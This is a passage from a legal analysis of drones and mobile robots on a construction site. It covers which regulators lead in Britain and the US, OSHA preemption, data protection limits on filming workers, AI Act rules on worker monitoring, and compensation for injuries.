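The battery raises a different problem, because a fault can start on the ground and cause harm in the air. If the technician fits a swollen battery, it might catch fire above the site office or cut out above the pavement. According to the maintenance chapter, the CAA leads on whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and HSE leads on the safety of people working on or around it. The dangerous goods chapter has a simpler test for cargo, giving CAA legislation priority if flight safety could have been affected at any time. Applied to drones, that test would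 give the CAA nearly every battery fault, including one that only burned the technician.

The hover at 14:07 matters most because a failure then could kill someone. The CAA leads on the conduct of the flight. HSE inspectors don't normally take enforcement action under legislation that the CAA enforces, such as on airworthiness and the conduct of pilots, but they do report their concerns. However, somebody scheduled the scaffolders to be there, and planning building work is not a flying activity.

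CAP 1484 lists five considerations for HSE when it decides whether to lead an investigation: which body has the right powers, whether the other body can keep the public safe, who knows most about the risk, who already visits the premises, and whether HSE's involvement is worth the resources. In the tower case, these considerations favour different regulators. The CAA knows more about drones, but HSE inspects building sites and can deal with all six employers. It would be reasonable for the CAA to investigate a flight that broke its authorisation, and for HSE to investigate the decision to put people underneath the drone.

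The regulators could write that down without renegotiating their memorandum, CAP 1484. The signatories can amend it at any time by written agreement, and a joint group that normally meets at least once a year can recommend new chapters. The offshore chapter would be a good model. The CAA sets the specification for helicopter decks on oil platforms and wind turbines, HSE accepts that specification as the standard for the companies that run them, and each regulator enforces its own part. For building sites, the CAA could specify how much clear space a drone dock needs, and HSE could expect principal contractors to provide it.

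### The agreement leaves everyone's duties in place

The memorandum sets out who will normally enforce the law but doesn't change the law itself, and CAP 1484 states that it is not a definitive account of enforcement responsibilities. The survey firm owes its duty under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act for the whole flight, including the hover. The principal contractor still has to coordinate the trades, and PUWER still applies to the drone as work equipment.

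The CAA notes that workplace legislation usually covers workers and the public anywhere in the country. Its page on the memorandum gives one exception, for crew on board. CAA's *UK regulatory framework for drones and other unmanned aircraft* tells operators that drone rules and authorisations "primarily address flight safety" and that operators must also obey other laws.

Suppose a motor fails during the hover and the drone injures a scaffolder, but the CAA finds no offence because the survey firm shows that it met every condition of its authorisation. HSE could still ask whether the firm could reasonably have flown before work started, or had marshals clear the scaffold for ten minutes. The authorisation would be good evidence that the firm took care, but it wouldn't settle that question. Arguing that the memorandum gives flights to the CAA might persuade HSE to let the CAA lead, but it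 wouldn't be a defence on its own.

The risk is that HSE leaves the case to the CAA because the drone was flying, and the CAA closes it because the pilot did nothing wrong. Nobody would then have looked at why the principal contractor's schedule put scaffolders under the route. The law leaves no gap here, but inspectors could create one by treating the agreement as a limit on their authority.

### How OSHA can lose its authority

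American law can remove the workplace regulator's authority altogether. Under section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Act does not apply to working conditions over which another federal agency exercises statutory authority affecting occupational safety or health. As Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer, Part XVII* points out, this displacement is in the text of the Act itself, whereas the British division rests on an agreement that the regulators can rewrite.

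OSHA's *Preemption by Other Agencies*, an archived chapter of staff guidance, sets out two questions: whether the other agency has power to regulate occupational safety or health, and whether it has used that power over the particular working condition. A "working condition" generally means a particular hazard, so an employer can be subject to FAA authority for one hazard and OSHA authority for another on the same shift.

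The law on when another agency displaces OSHA favours employers in some respects. Another agency's rule can displace OSHA even if the rule also protects the public, unless it affects workers only incidentally. OSHA can't avoid this by arguing that the rule is too weak. The other agency can also displace OSHA by formally deciding to leave a hazard unregulated.

Other points favour OSHA. Displacement is an affirmative defence, so the employer must prove it, including that the other agency can enforce its requirement against that employer rather than against someone else involved in the work. But OSHA's local offices must consider whether another agency has displaced OSHA's authority before they issue a citation, and must not issue one if it has. An uncertain office might decide not to pursue the case.

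### A drilling barge, a maintenance manual and a cabin crew

The Supreme Court explained the limits of displacement in *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002). In June 1997 an explosion on a drilling barge in Louisiana waters killed four workers and injured two. OSHA cited the company for failing to evacuate the barge, prepare an emergency response plan and train employees in emergency response. The company argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate safety on the vessel, and a federal appeals court agreed.

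The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the statute displaces OSHA only when another agency exercises its authority. The Coast Guard regulates "inspected" vessels in detail, but the barge was uninspected. The Coast Guard had made only limited rules for uninspected vessels, such as those on life preservers and fire extinguishers, and none covered the failures OSHA had cited. The Coast Guard's investigation of the explosion didn't displace OSHA either.

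An agency can exercise its authority without writing a detailed regulation. FAA rules require airlines to keep and follow maintenance manuals. In a 1980 case against Northwest Airlines, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears challenges to OSHA citations, accepted that safety instructions in such a manual can displace OSHA for the conditions they cover. OSHA's chapter gives another example, a requirement on a pesticide label that the Environmental Protection Agency has approved.

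Agencies can also give up authority they have claimed. For decades the FAA claimed authority over all the working conditions of aircraft crew. According to Adams and Reese's *Workplace Safety on the Airport Ramp*, the FAA published a draft policy in 2012 and a final one in 2013 acknowledging that it had not used its authority over every condition affecting cabin crew. In March 2014 OSHA began enforcing three of its standards for cabin crew, covering noise, hazardous chemicals and blood-borne infections, and the two agencies signed a memorandum that August. The arrangement still does not cover pilots on the flight deck.

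Lawyers disagree about what the agencies' memoranda mean for ground staff. An article in the National Law Review describes OSHA as responsible for maintenance and ground support personnel, and the FAA for aircraft "in operation". The law firm Adams and Reese writes that neither memorandum dealt with ground personnel, so each case needs its own analysis under section 4(b)(1). The second account fits better with the maintenance rulings, which would make little sense if OSHA automatically had authority over every mechanic.

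The memoranda are a poor guide to drones. Under them, an aircraft is "in operation" from when the first crew member boards until the last one leaves. Nobody boards a drone, so it would never be in operation. Britain's rules on crew have the same problem.

### Does Part 107 displace workplace law when a drone hits a worker?

No court ruling, Review Commission decision or OSHA statement appears to answer this question. OSHA's drone directive covers only its own use of drones, for example to collect evidence in places dangerous for inspectors. The Texas Department of Insurance lists the General Duty Clause alongside the FAA's rules, as if both applied to a drone flown too close to workers, but a state agency's fact sheet doesn't bind OSHA or the courts.

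In a simple example, a roofing contractor in Texas flies its own 2 kg drone to photograph a roof. The drone hits one of the contractor's roofers, who is laying shingles and has no part in the flight. OSHA cites the contractor under the General Duty Clause, and the contractor raises section 4(b)(1) as a defense.

The contractor can argue that the FAA has regulated exactly this hazard in section 107.39, its rule on flying over people. The conditions for Category 3 drones refer to restricted sites, a term that seems to describe a workplace. The FAA can enforce the rule against the contractor as well as the pilot, because it defines operating an aircraft to include causing or authorising its use. The rule also protects the public, but under OSHA's own test that doesn't prevent it from displacing OSHA's authority. OSHA couldn't rebut the argument by saying that the FAA's injury limits are too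 lenient.

The contractor would have an even better argument on some flights. If it needed a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, the FAA might require it to keep people away from the area below. That condition would closely resemble the approved maintenance manual, because it would be a specific safety requirement that the FAA could enforce against the contractor.

OSHA can answer that Part 107 is mainly about safe flying. It doesn't require an employer to tell roofers when a drone is coming, schedule their work away from its route, or give them a way to stop the flight. *Mallard Bay* involved similar gaps, since the Coast Guard had some safety rules but none on emergency planning or training. OSHA could add that any benefit to workers is incidental, because section 107.39 protects a roofer in the same way as a passerby.

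OSHA's construction standard for helicopters that lift loads, section 1926.551, provides some support for its side. It keeps unauthorised people at least 50 feet from turning rotors, and operators are expected to follow FAA regulations as well. This implies that both agencies can regulate the same job. But in reply to a 2011 letter about helicopters in power-line work, OSHA wrote that FAA authority might prevent it from enforcing its rules on the working conditions of aircraft crew, and that it decides this case by case.

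Authority will most likely be split by hazard. The contractor has the better argument on the decision to fly above the roofer, because the FAA has a detailed rule on this. OSHA has the better argument on the missing briefing and the work schedule. It should also keep authority over charging, battery changes and repairs on the ground, because Part 107 has no equivalent of the airlines' approved manuals. That could change if the FAA's final Part 108 rule requires approved procedures for ground staff.

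Other federal remedies would remain if OSHA lost the overflight claim. The FAA's maximum civil fine is higher than OSHA's for a serious violation, but an FAA case would be about the flight and would do little to make the contractor reorganise its site.

Of the six employers on the tower, the survey firm has the best defence that section 4(b)(1) displaces OSHA's authority, because the FAA can enforce the overflight rule against it. But it wouldn't need that defence, because under the General Duty Clause OSHA can cite only employers whose own workers are exposed to the hazard. The electricians' employer would need the defence, but it could hardly claim that the FAA's rule was enforceable against it, because it doesn't operate the drone.

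In states such as California, which run their own workplace safety programmes, section 4(b)(1) doesn't apply directly. Some of these states have a similar clause in their own law, and federal aviation law may override a state rule even without one. FAA's *UAS Fact Sheet* (2023) gives examples of state and local laws that would probably raise that problem and others that probably wouldn't. A state rule requiring workers to receive a briefing seems less likely to be overridden than one setting how far a drone must stay from them in the air, because the second comes close to regulating flight.

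OSHA's rules on recording injuries still apply when the FAA's rules have displaced OSHA's authority over a flight. An employer covered by those recording rules would have to log the roofer's injury if it was serious enough to record.

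## What may the machine record about the people around it?

The drone and the wheeled robot both record people as well as the building. Scaffolders and pedestrians appear in the drone's pictures, and the robot has to detect people to avoid them. Data protection law limits what firms may do with those images, even when nobody is hurt and HSE and the CAA have nothing to investigate. The EU applies the GDPR, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, with much the same principles.

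### When a camera counts

An image is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a living person. A clear face or a name on a hard hat is enough. Even the time and place might be enough, if only one plasterer was on the ninth floor that morning.

The leading case on filming passers-by comes from the Czech Republic. After vandals had broken windows at his family home several times, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves that covered his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After another attack, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom complained that the filming was unlawful. Ryneš replied that he had filmed for purely personal or household purposes, which the law exempts.

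In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) refused the exemption because the camera covered a public space, even though only in part. A national court could still weigh Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, according to the CJEU's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

A building firm could never claim the household exemption. The case is relevant to the tower because the drone's camera has a similar view, with property in front, a public path below and a neighbour's home opposite. The survey firm may have a good reason to film the façade, but it owes duties to the pedestrians and residents who appear in the footage.

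A moving camera makes those duties harder to meet. Ryneš could check his camera's field of view once and put up a sign. The drone's view changes as it flies, and the robot may turn a corner and film someone changing into work clothes in an unfinished room. The firms therefore have to assess each machine's whole route.

### Who answers for the footage?

A data controller can hand work to a processor, which handles personal data only on the controller's instructions. Companies that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers. They must agree who will inform people and answer their requests, though anyone they film can complain about either company. A company's role depends more on what it actually does than on the label in its contract.

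On the tower, the roles would probably fall as follows:

| Party | What it does with the footage | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Receives progress photographs in which nobody is recognisable | No duties for those images, but a controller if it asks for footage of workers |
| Principal contractor | Decides that the machines will record progress and near misses | Controller |
| Survey firm | Flies the agreed route and delivers the images | Processor, but a controller for any footage it keeps for its own purposes |
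| Robot's supplier | Views video to diagnose faults | Processor, if it does nothing else with the video |
| Software vendor | Analyses the images and may keep some to improve its product | Processor for the analysis, controller for the product development |
| Electricians' employer | Obtains a clip of one of its workers | Controller of its copy |

The software vendor is the easiest to overlook. If its standard terms allow it to train a detector on customers' footage, a principal contractor that accepts them has agreed to give workers' images to another controller and needs a lawful reason to do so. Vendors also have duties when they act as processors. In *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), a review of its 2025 cases, the French data protection authority CNIL reminded processors to secure the data, follow the controller's instructions and delete everything when the contract ends.

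A client can't avoid responsibility just by letting a contractor run the system. In 2018 the CJEU held, in a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on people's doorsteps, that a body can be a joint controller without having access to the data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO 2024) has applied joint control to workplaces. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance at 38 leisure centres. Serco ran the centres for community trusts and was a joint controller with the trust at 32 of them, so the ICO sent enforcement notices to seven trusts as well as to Serco Leisure and Serco Jersey.

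### Why a worker's consent rarely counts

Every use of personal data needs one of the lawful bases in the GDPR. Consent is one of them, but it has to be freely given, and a worker who fears losing the job can't easily refuse. Consent that workers give by signing an induction sheet on a building site may therefore not be valid.

The ICO applied that reasoning to Serco. The company had scanned more than 2,000 employees, told them they had to be scanned to get paid, and offered no clear alternative. Given the imbalance of power, the ICO thought it unlikely that staff would feel able to say no. It also found that Serco had not shown why it needed the scans when ID cards or fobs would do. The ICO gave Serco and the trusts three months to stop and to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep. Serco told Personnel Today that it would comply.

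Consent also has a practical problem, because people can withdraw it. If an electrician withdrew consent halfway through a shift, the robot would have to stop filming them, even in a crowded corridor.

Most firms will rely on legitimate interests instead. The controller has to identify a real interest, show that the filming is necessary for it, and check that people's rights don't outweigh it. Collision avoidance passes fairly easily, since a mobile robot that can't detect people is dangerous. A live video feed to the site manager's phone would probably fail the necessity test.

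Face recognition needs both a lawful basis and the separate condition that the law requires for biometric data. Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Serco had established neither. A detector that finds a human shape doesn't normally use biometric data in this sense, because it doesn't identify the person. The robot on the tower doesn't need to know who is in its way, so the contractor should ask the supplier to disable any recognition feature.

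Agreements with workers' representatives can't replace a lawful basis either. In the CJEU's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), a German employer had introduced the personnel software Workday under an agreement with its works council, the employees' elected representative body. The agreement let the employer send specified data to its parent company's server in the United States. An employee, MK, sued for damages, arguing that the company had sent more data than the agreement allowed. According to CMS's *European Court of Justice*, another law firm's account, German labour courts had largely given employers and works councils some leeway over such agreements. The CJEU rejected that leeway and held that the agreements must satisfy the GDPR's general rules and that courts may review them in full.

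Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee only €200 in 2025. Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports that the court never reviewed the agreement itself, because he had narrowed his claim during the hearing. Claimants still have to prove harm. In December 2025 Denmark's Supreme Court refused compensation after a thief stole a laptop holding data on about 20,000 residents of one municipality, because nobody could show that anyone had looked at the data. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national judgments, includes the ruling.

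National law can still give workers' representatives a say in monitoring. French employers must consult the works council before they monitor staff. Under article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute, an employer generally needs a union agreement or the labour inspectorate's permission to install equipment that could monitor workers remotely. In *AI Systems at the Workplace*, Ghionzoli (2024) counts such bargaining and impact assessments among the best protections against workplace drones. *K GmbH* doesn't weaken that argument, because the ruling only prevents agreements from lowering the GDPR's standards.

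### Telling people, and filming in secret

Controllers must tell people who is filming, why, on what legal basis and for how long they will keep the images. Savage, a construction lawyer, points out in *Drones*, which seems to predate the GDPR, that people outside a site are unlikely to realise that a drone high above is recording them. He passes on the ICO's suggestions that operators wear highly visible clothing or put up signs. Clothing won't help at the tower, because the pilot sits in an office across the city. The contractor could put a sign on the hoarding with the flight times and a link to the full notice, and send the same information to the flats.

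The site induction can give workers most of the information a privacy notice would, but some people may miss it. In the Amazon case described below, French investigators found that the company had not made sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. Agency labourers who come to the tower for one day could easily miss this information too.

The European Court of Human Rights has decided two cases on what happens when employers don't tell people about monitoring. The court is separate from the EU, and British courts must take its judgments into account. The first case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer whose employer asked him to open a messaging account for customers and banned personal use of it. In 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, including some to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life, and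 then dismissed him.

In 2017 the court's Grand Chamber ruled for Bărbulescu because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. It told national courts to consider prior notice, the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons, less intrusive options, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards.

Two years later, in *López Ribalda*, the same factors favoured the employer. A Spanish supermarket manager had found monthly stock losses of thousands of euros. He installed visible cameras at the exits and hidden ones over the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. The recordings showed thefts, and the company dismissed fourteen people. The Grand Chamber found no violation of their right to private life. The employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the hidden cameras ran for only ten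 days, and they filmed an area open to customers. The judges warned that a slight suspicion would not be enough to justify covert filming.

Regulators take a similar view. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) describes a company that hid cameras in its workplace to catch thieves. CNIL fined the company partly because it couldn't show that the system was temporary and proportionate. A contractor that secretly sent its scanning robot past the tool store every night to look for thieves would have to show the same thing.

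### How much, and for how long?

Data minimisation means that a controller may collect and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. CNIL's case against Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, is the most detailed test of that principle in the workplace.

Each warehouse worker carried a scanner that recorded every item they handled. Amazon turned the scans into indicators of each person's quality, productivity and inactivity, and kept them for 31 days. In CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners. It objected to the 31 days and to three indicators:

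- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged scanners that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL thought the inactivity indicators could force employees to justify every pause. It argued that supervisors already had live data and could otherwise use weekly totals. In December 2023, it fined the company €32 million.

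Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled all three indicators lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* sets out the reasons. The fast-scan alert was used to detect handling errors and did not set a pace for workers. The idle-time alert appeared only after ten continuous minutes and did not govern legal breaks. The court treated the latency indicator as covering only the periods around scheduled breaks, which is narrower than CNIL's description.

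Amazon lost on retention because the GDPR requires the controller to prove that it complies, and the company couldn't show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days for each of its purposes. It had not contested CNIL's other findings, which included incomplete camera notices and a camera login shared by several people, as is probably common in site offices.

The two decisions differ mainly over how to judge intrusion. CNIL considered the constant pressure on workers who know the system logs every pause. The court looked at when each alert is triggered and what it is for. By the court's reasoning, a robot that saves a record only when it comes too close to someone has a good chance of being lawful, while one that keeps a month of video in case it proves useful does not. But the ruling concerned scanner logs, and video usually reveals more about a person.

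L&E Global's *France* (2026), a bulletin for employment lawyers, reports that CNIL fined 16 organisations in 2025 for filming staff unlawfully, with fines between €5,000 and €100,000. CNIL regards permanent filming of employees as unlawful except in unusual circumstances, such as a specific theft problem. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* describes a December 2024 case in which an employer had continuously recorded sound and pictures of staff at their desks and during breaks.

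A scanning robot that passes each worker once a day is far from that, but a bricklaying robot whose cameras face the same labourer for eight hours comes much closer.

### The impact assessment

A controller must write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. Systematic filming of workers by a new type of machine will usually qualify. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out the precautions. Where appropriate, the controller should ask the people affected for their views. If a high risk remains despite the precautions, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

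The exercise can reveal trade-offs that a safety assessment would miss. Flying the drone at 6:30 a.m. keeps it away from workers and pedestrians, but most residents of the flats will be at home then, some with their curtains open. The survey firm could keep the early slot if it programmed the camera to face the tower throughout and to stop recording on the side nearest the flats.

The clearest regulatory decision on drones concerns French police forces, which used camera drones during the 2020 lockdown to check that people were obeying the rules, and later flew them over demonstrations. In January 2021 CNIL reprimanded the interior ministry, which it has no power to fine, and ordered it to stop drone flights that captured personal data until a law authorised them. The ministry had not carried out an impact assessment or informed the public. Its software blurred people, but only after the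 drone had sent its pictures to the ground, and officers could switch the blurring off. Parliament passed a law on police drones a year later.

No court or data protection authority appears to have published a decision from 2025 or 2026 about a drone or robot filming people at work. Unpublished decisions may exist. CNIL, the French data protection authority, issued 67 of its 83 sanctions in 2025 under a simplified procedure, and according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, CNIL never publishes those decisions.

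### The unclipped scaffolder

To learn from near misses, a safety manager will want to keep footage that privacy law would require the site to delete. The problem is harder when footage recorded for one safety purpose shows a different danger.

Suppose the robot is scanning the eleventh floor, which has no outer wall yet. Its collision-avoidance cameras record a scaffolder at the open edge with his safety line hanging loose. Workers were told at induction that the robot films only to avoid hitting them. The principal contractor owns the footage, and another firm employs the scaffolder.

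The contractor can easily justify using the images to protect the unclipped worker. Whoever sees them should stop the work at once, and a contractor that watched him and did nothing would struggle to defend itself under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. The contractor can then tell the worker's employer, without sending the video, that someone was unclipped on the eleventh floor at 10:40.

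Using the data to discipline the man is harder to justify. The GDPR allows a controller to reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The main considerations are how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. Here the purposes are fairly closely linked, because both concern safety on the same floor. The context and the consequences count against the employer, because the induction promised a narrow use and the man could lose his job.

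The employer has serious arguments. An unclipped scaffolder endangers himself and anyone below him, and he may have broken his own legal duty to take reasonable care. A firm that ignores a breach it knows about might be blamed after the next fall. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 may also make the employer's case easier, because it treats some new purposes for data, including the detection of crime, as automatically compatible with the original one, and an employee who fails to take reasonable care commits an offence. But this is a strained reading of a provision about catching offenders, and few employers would want to test it in a case about a safety line.

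The scaffolder can answer that the contractor could have enforced the rule less intrusively by sending a supervisor up to look. Unlike the supermarket in *López Ribalda*, the contractor suspected nobody beforehand. He can add that workers who expect punishment will avoid the robot or cover its lens, and that some will stop reporting near misses. The site would then lose more safety information than one disciplinary case could provide.

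Courts may consider the footage even if the employer shouldn't have used it. British employment tribunals usually admit relevant evidence. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that judges could consider recordings from an openly installed camera that showed deliberate misconduct, even if the surveillance didn't fully comply with data protection law. So the scaffolder might lose his unfair dismissal claim and still have a valid complaint to the data protection authority.

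On these facts, the employer should use the footage to stop the work and have a supervisor check, because the scaffolder may have been clipped to a second line outside the picture. Any discipline should be based on what the supervisor finds. An exception makes sense for conduct so dangerous that no reasonable employer could overlook it, such as removing the guard rail above an open walkway. The ICO's former employment code allowed a similar exception. If the contractor wants to use the robot to enforce safety rules generally, it should say so in advance, repeat the impact assessment and give workers a chance to explain.

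Software that looks for violations will also make mistakes. Suppose it checks 200 sightings of workers near open edges in a day, and in 4 of them the worker is unclipped. If it catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will produce on average 3.8 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones. Nearly three in four alerts would be about a worker who had done nothing wrong. That might be acceptable if an alert only sends a supervisor to look, but not if it goes straight into a personnel file.

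### Recording less

Some of the conflict disappears if the machine collects less. A robot can process camera frames on board, use them to steer and overwrite them within seconds. It still processes personal data during those seconds, but nobody can misuse the frames once they are overwritten. The police drone case shows that blurring has to happen before the pictures leave the machine, and that staff shouldn't be able to reverse it.

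Different records can also have different lifetimes. A reasonable schedule for the tower would be:

| Record | Purpose | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera frames | Steering around people | Seconds |
| Encrypted recent video on the robot | Checking an incident that someone reports | Two days |
| Blurred near-miss clip | Weekly safety review | Until the review has dealt with it |
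| Near-miss log with time, floor, distance and speed, but no images | Finding dangerous places | Until the tower is finished |
| Unblurred clip of an accident | Investigation and claims | Until both have ended |

The two-day buffer is needed because the robot otherwise saves a clip only when its software detects a near miss. If the robot failed to detect a man kneeling behind a stack of plasterboard and passed within a few centimetres of him, the most useful evidence would be deleted within seconds. With the buffer, the man can report the incident at the end of his shift and somebody can save the video.

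Numerical logs also help meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement to keep records of safety decisions for a year. An entry such as "Person detected at 2.1 m, robot stopped" meets much of that requirement without recording a face. A flight data recorder is less of a privacy problem than a camera for the same reason. But a log that includes times and places can still identify someone when combined with a shift list.

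Deleting images also makes it harder for makers to improve their detectors, because engineers learn from the pictures the detectors got wrong. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, note that construction companies are often reluctant to share site images, which already limits this kind of software. Makers could stage the difficult scenes with paid volunteers, though staged scenes will miss some of the odd postures seen on a real site.

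Electronic tags are the usual alternative to cameras. Each worker wears a small radio tag, and the robot slows down when one comes near. The system needs no pictures and works through dust and darkness. But Naderi and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that radio systems need careful placement and regular recalibration, and that walls and materials make them less accurate as the site changes. Tags also don't protect anyone who isn't wearing one, such as a delivery driver, and they can't show whether a scaffolder has clipped on.

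Tags can be more intrusive than cameras if the contractor stores the tags' signals. A camera on a robot sees each person for a few minutes, while a tag could record every trip to the toilet. Ghionzoli argues that location data linked to a person are always personal data. The National Law Review reports that CNIL has penalised employers who tracked staff vehicles continuously without letting staff switch the tracking off during breaks. The contractor rarely needs to know who came too close to the robot, so it could hand out unnumbered tags from a box each morning and make the robot react to them without storing anything.

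Naderi and colleagues tested a third option, which is to convert images to text. Their robot drives itself around and sends camera frames to a model that describes each scene. Other models find the relevant safety rules, check the description against them and write a report. In a laboratory with three staged scenarios, the system missed few hazards, and its false alarms were roughly in line with those of leading commercial models. The team argues that cloud-based models are poorly suited to sensitive sites, so an on-site version would be better for privacy.

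A text report reveals less than a video, but "worker without a harness, north edge, 10:40" could still identify that worker. A robot designed to write such reports also monitors workers' conduct far more closely than one that only steers around them.

### When watching workers becomes high-risk AI

Which EU rules apply to the software will depend on that difference in purpose. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will treat AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Systems for some narrow tasks are exempt unless they profile individuals.

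A detector that only stops the robot from hitting people isn't intended for any of those uses. Its rules will come through machinery law, which need not include the AI Act's duty to inform workers. That duty would apply if the contractor bought software that scored each trade on its use of harnesses. Employers will also have to assign a competent person to oversee such a system and tell individuals when it helps make decisions about them. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. After the Amazon ruling, an employer should be ready to explain why those logs need to name anyone.

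Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and conformity assessment. A site manager in Lyon who starts using the robot's person detector to rate the scaffolders might make the contractor responsible for software it didn't write. A manager who did the same in England would face only data protection and employment law, because the Act doesn't apply in Great Britain.

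Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover software that detects when a crane operator is tired, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a worker's protection depends on the state. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees' data at larger companies since 2023. Most states have no comparable law for workers.

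Illinois has the strictest biometric law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. People can sue without proving actual harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. Under that ruling, a contractor that unlawfully scanned 300 workers twice a day for 200 days could in theory have owed $120 million even if it was only negligent. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once, which would cut the total to $300,000.

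Texas also requires notice and consent, and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. A tower in Dallas would therefore carry less risk of a mass claim than one in Chicago.

Illinois lets an employer make signing the consent release a condition of employment, whereas Britain's ICO objected to Serco's scans partly because staff had no real choice. Illinois law gives workers information and a right to damages, but no right to refuse the scan and keep the job.

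Ordinary cameras mostly fall outside these biometric laws. The Illinois act excludes photographs, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it didn't cover numerical face descriptions that Facebook created but couldn't use to identify anyone. By that reasoning, a robot that detects people without recognising them should also fall outside the act, but its owner should get the supplier to confirm in writing how the detector works.

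### When the inspector brings a drone

Workplace regulators also fly cameras over sites. OSHA's directive on drones (2021) tells inspectors to seek the employer's express consent before launching one, though the consent needn't be in writing. The pilot should explain the altitude, the route and the safety measures. If the employer refuses, the inspector reports the reasons to the area director, who decides whether the inspection can go ahead without a drone. If it can't, OSHA's lawyers consider whether to seek a warrant.

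The employer gives consent for the drone flight, because the US Constitution protects businesses from searches without a warrant. Workers have no say in the decision, but OSHA must notify those near the flight before the drone takes off. The directive doesn't require OSHA to tell them how long it will keep their images, although a European data controller would normally have to do so.

OSHA also limits its own drone flights more than the FAA requires. Its drones may fly over only the flight team and people under cover, because the directive doesn't use the FAA's four categories for other flights over people. OSHA may also use private employers' drones. If the tower were in Texas, the survey firm's drone could collect evidence against the principal contractor that hired the firm.

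British inspectors don't need consent, because section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act lets them enter a workplace and take the photographs and recordings they consider necessary for an investigation. A drone flight would still have to comply with aviation law. In January 2026 Ireland's workplace regulator, the HSA (2026), signed an agreement with AirNav Ireland, which manages the country's air traffic, to allow short-notice drone flights in controlled airspace after serious accidents. The HSA's regional team of pilots collects images for investigation files and possible prosecutions, but the announcement doesn't mention the privacy of workers who appear in the images.

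## Who pays when the machine hurts someone?

Fines for breaking safety or aviation law go to the state, so an injured person normally has to claim compensation separately. In England, the difficulty of that claim depends on which machine caused the injury.

Suppose the wheeled robot hits an electrician working for one of the tower's subcontractors as she steps out of a doorway on the ninth floor. She falls and breaks her shoulder, with losses of, say, £40,000 for pain, lost wages and physiotherapy. To claim that money, she generally has to prove that someone was careless. If the survey firm's drone had instead come down on her while she was working on an open floor slab, causing the same injury and losses, she could claim from the drone's owner without proving that anyone was at fault.

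### The robot claim

Before October 2013, some workers could claim compensation more easily because section 47 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act let them sue over breaches of safety regulations. An employer could breach some of those regulations despite taking every reasonable precaution. In 2000 the Court of Appeal held the Post Office liable to a postman whose bicycle brake had snapped, although no inspection would have revealed the weakness.

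Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed the right to sue for breach of health and safety regulations, except where regulations restore it, which they do mainly for new and expectant mothers. The Act's notes trace the change to a 2011 review by Professor Löfstedt, who thought it potentially unfair that employers had to pay despite having done all that was reasonable. The general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 have never supported a private claim.

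That leaves negligence, for which the electrician must show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was not too remote a consequence. Safety regulations still help her. The law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2013) expected claimants to keep citing them to show what a reasonable employer does. If the principal contractor had given nobody on the ninth floor a way to stop the robot, the PUWER rule on stop controls would support her case.

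A criminal conviction would help her more. She bears the burden of proof in a negligence claim, whereas the firm bears it in a prosecution under the 1974 Act. But the Civil Evidence Act 1968 lets her rely on a conviction in her claim, and the firm then has to show that the conviction was wrong. If HSE doesn't prosecute, she has to prove the case herself.

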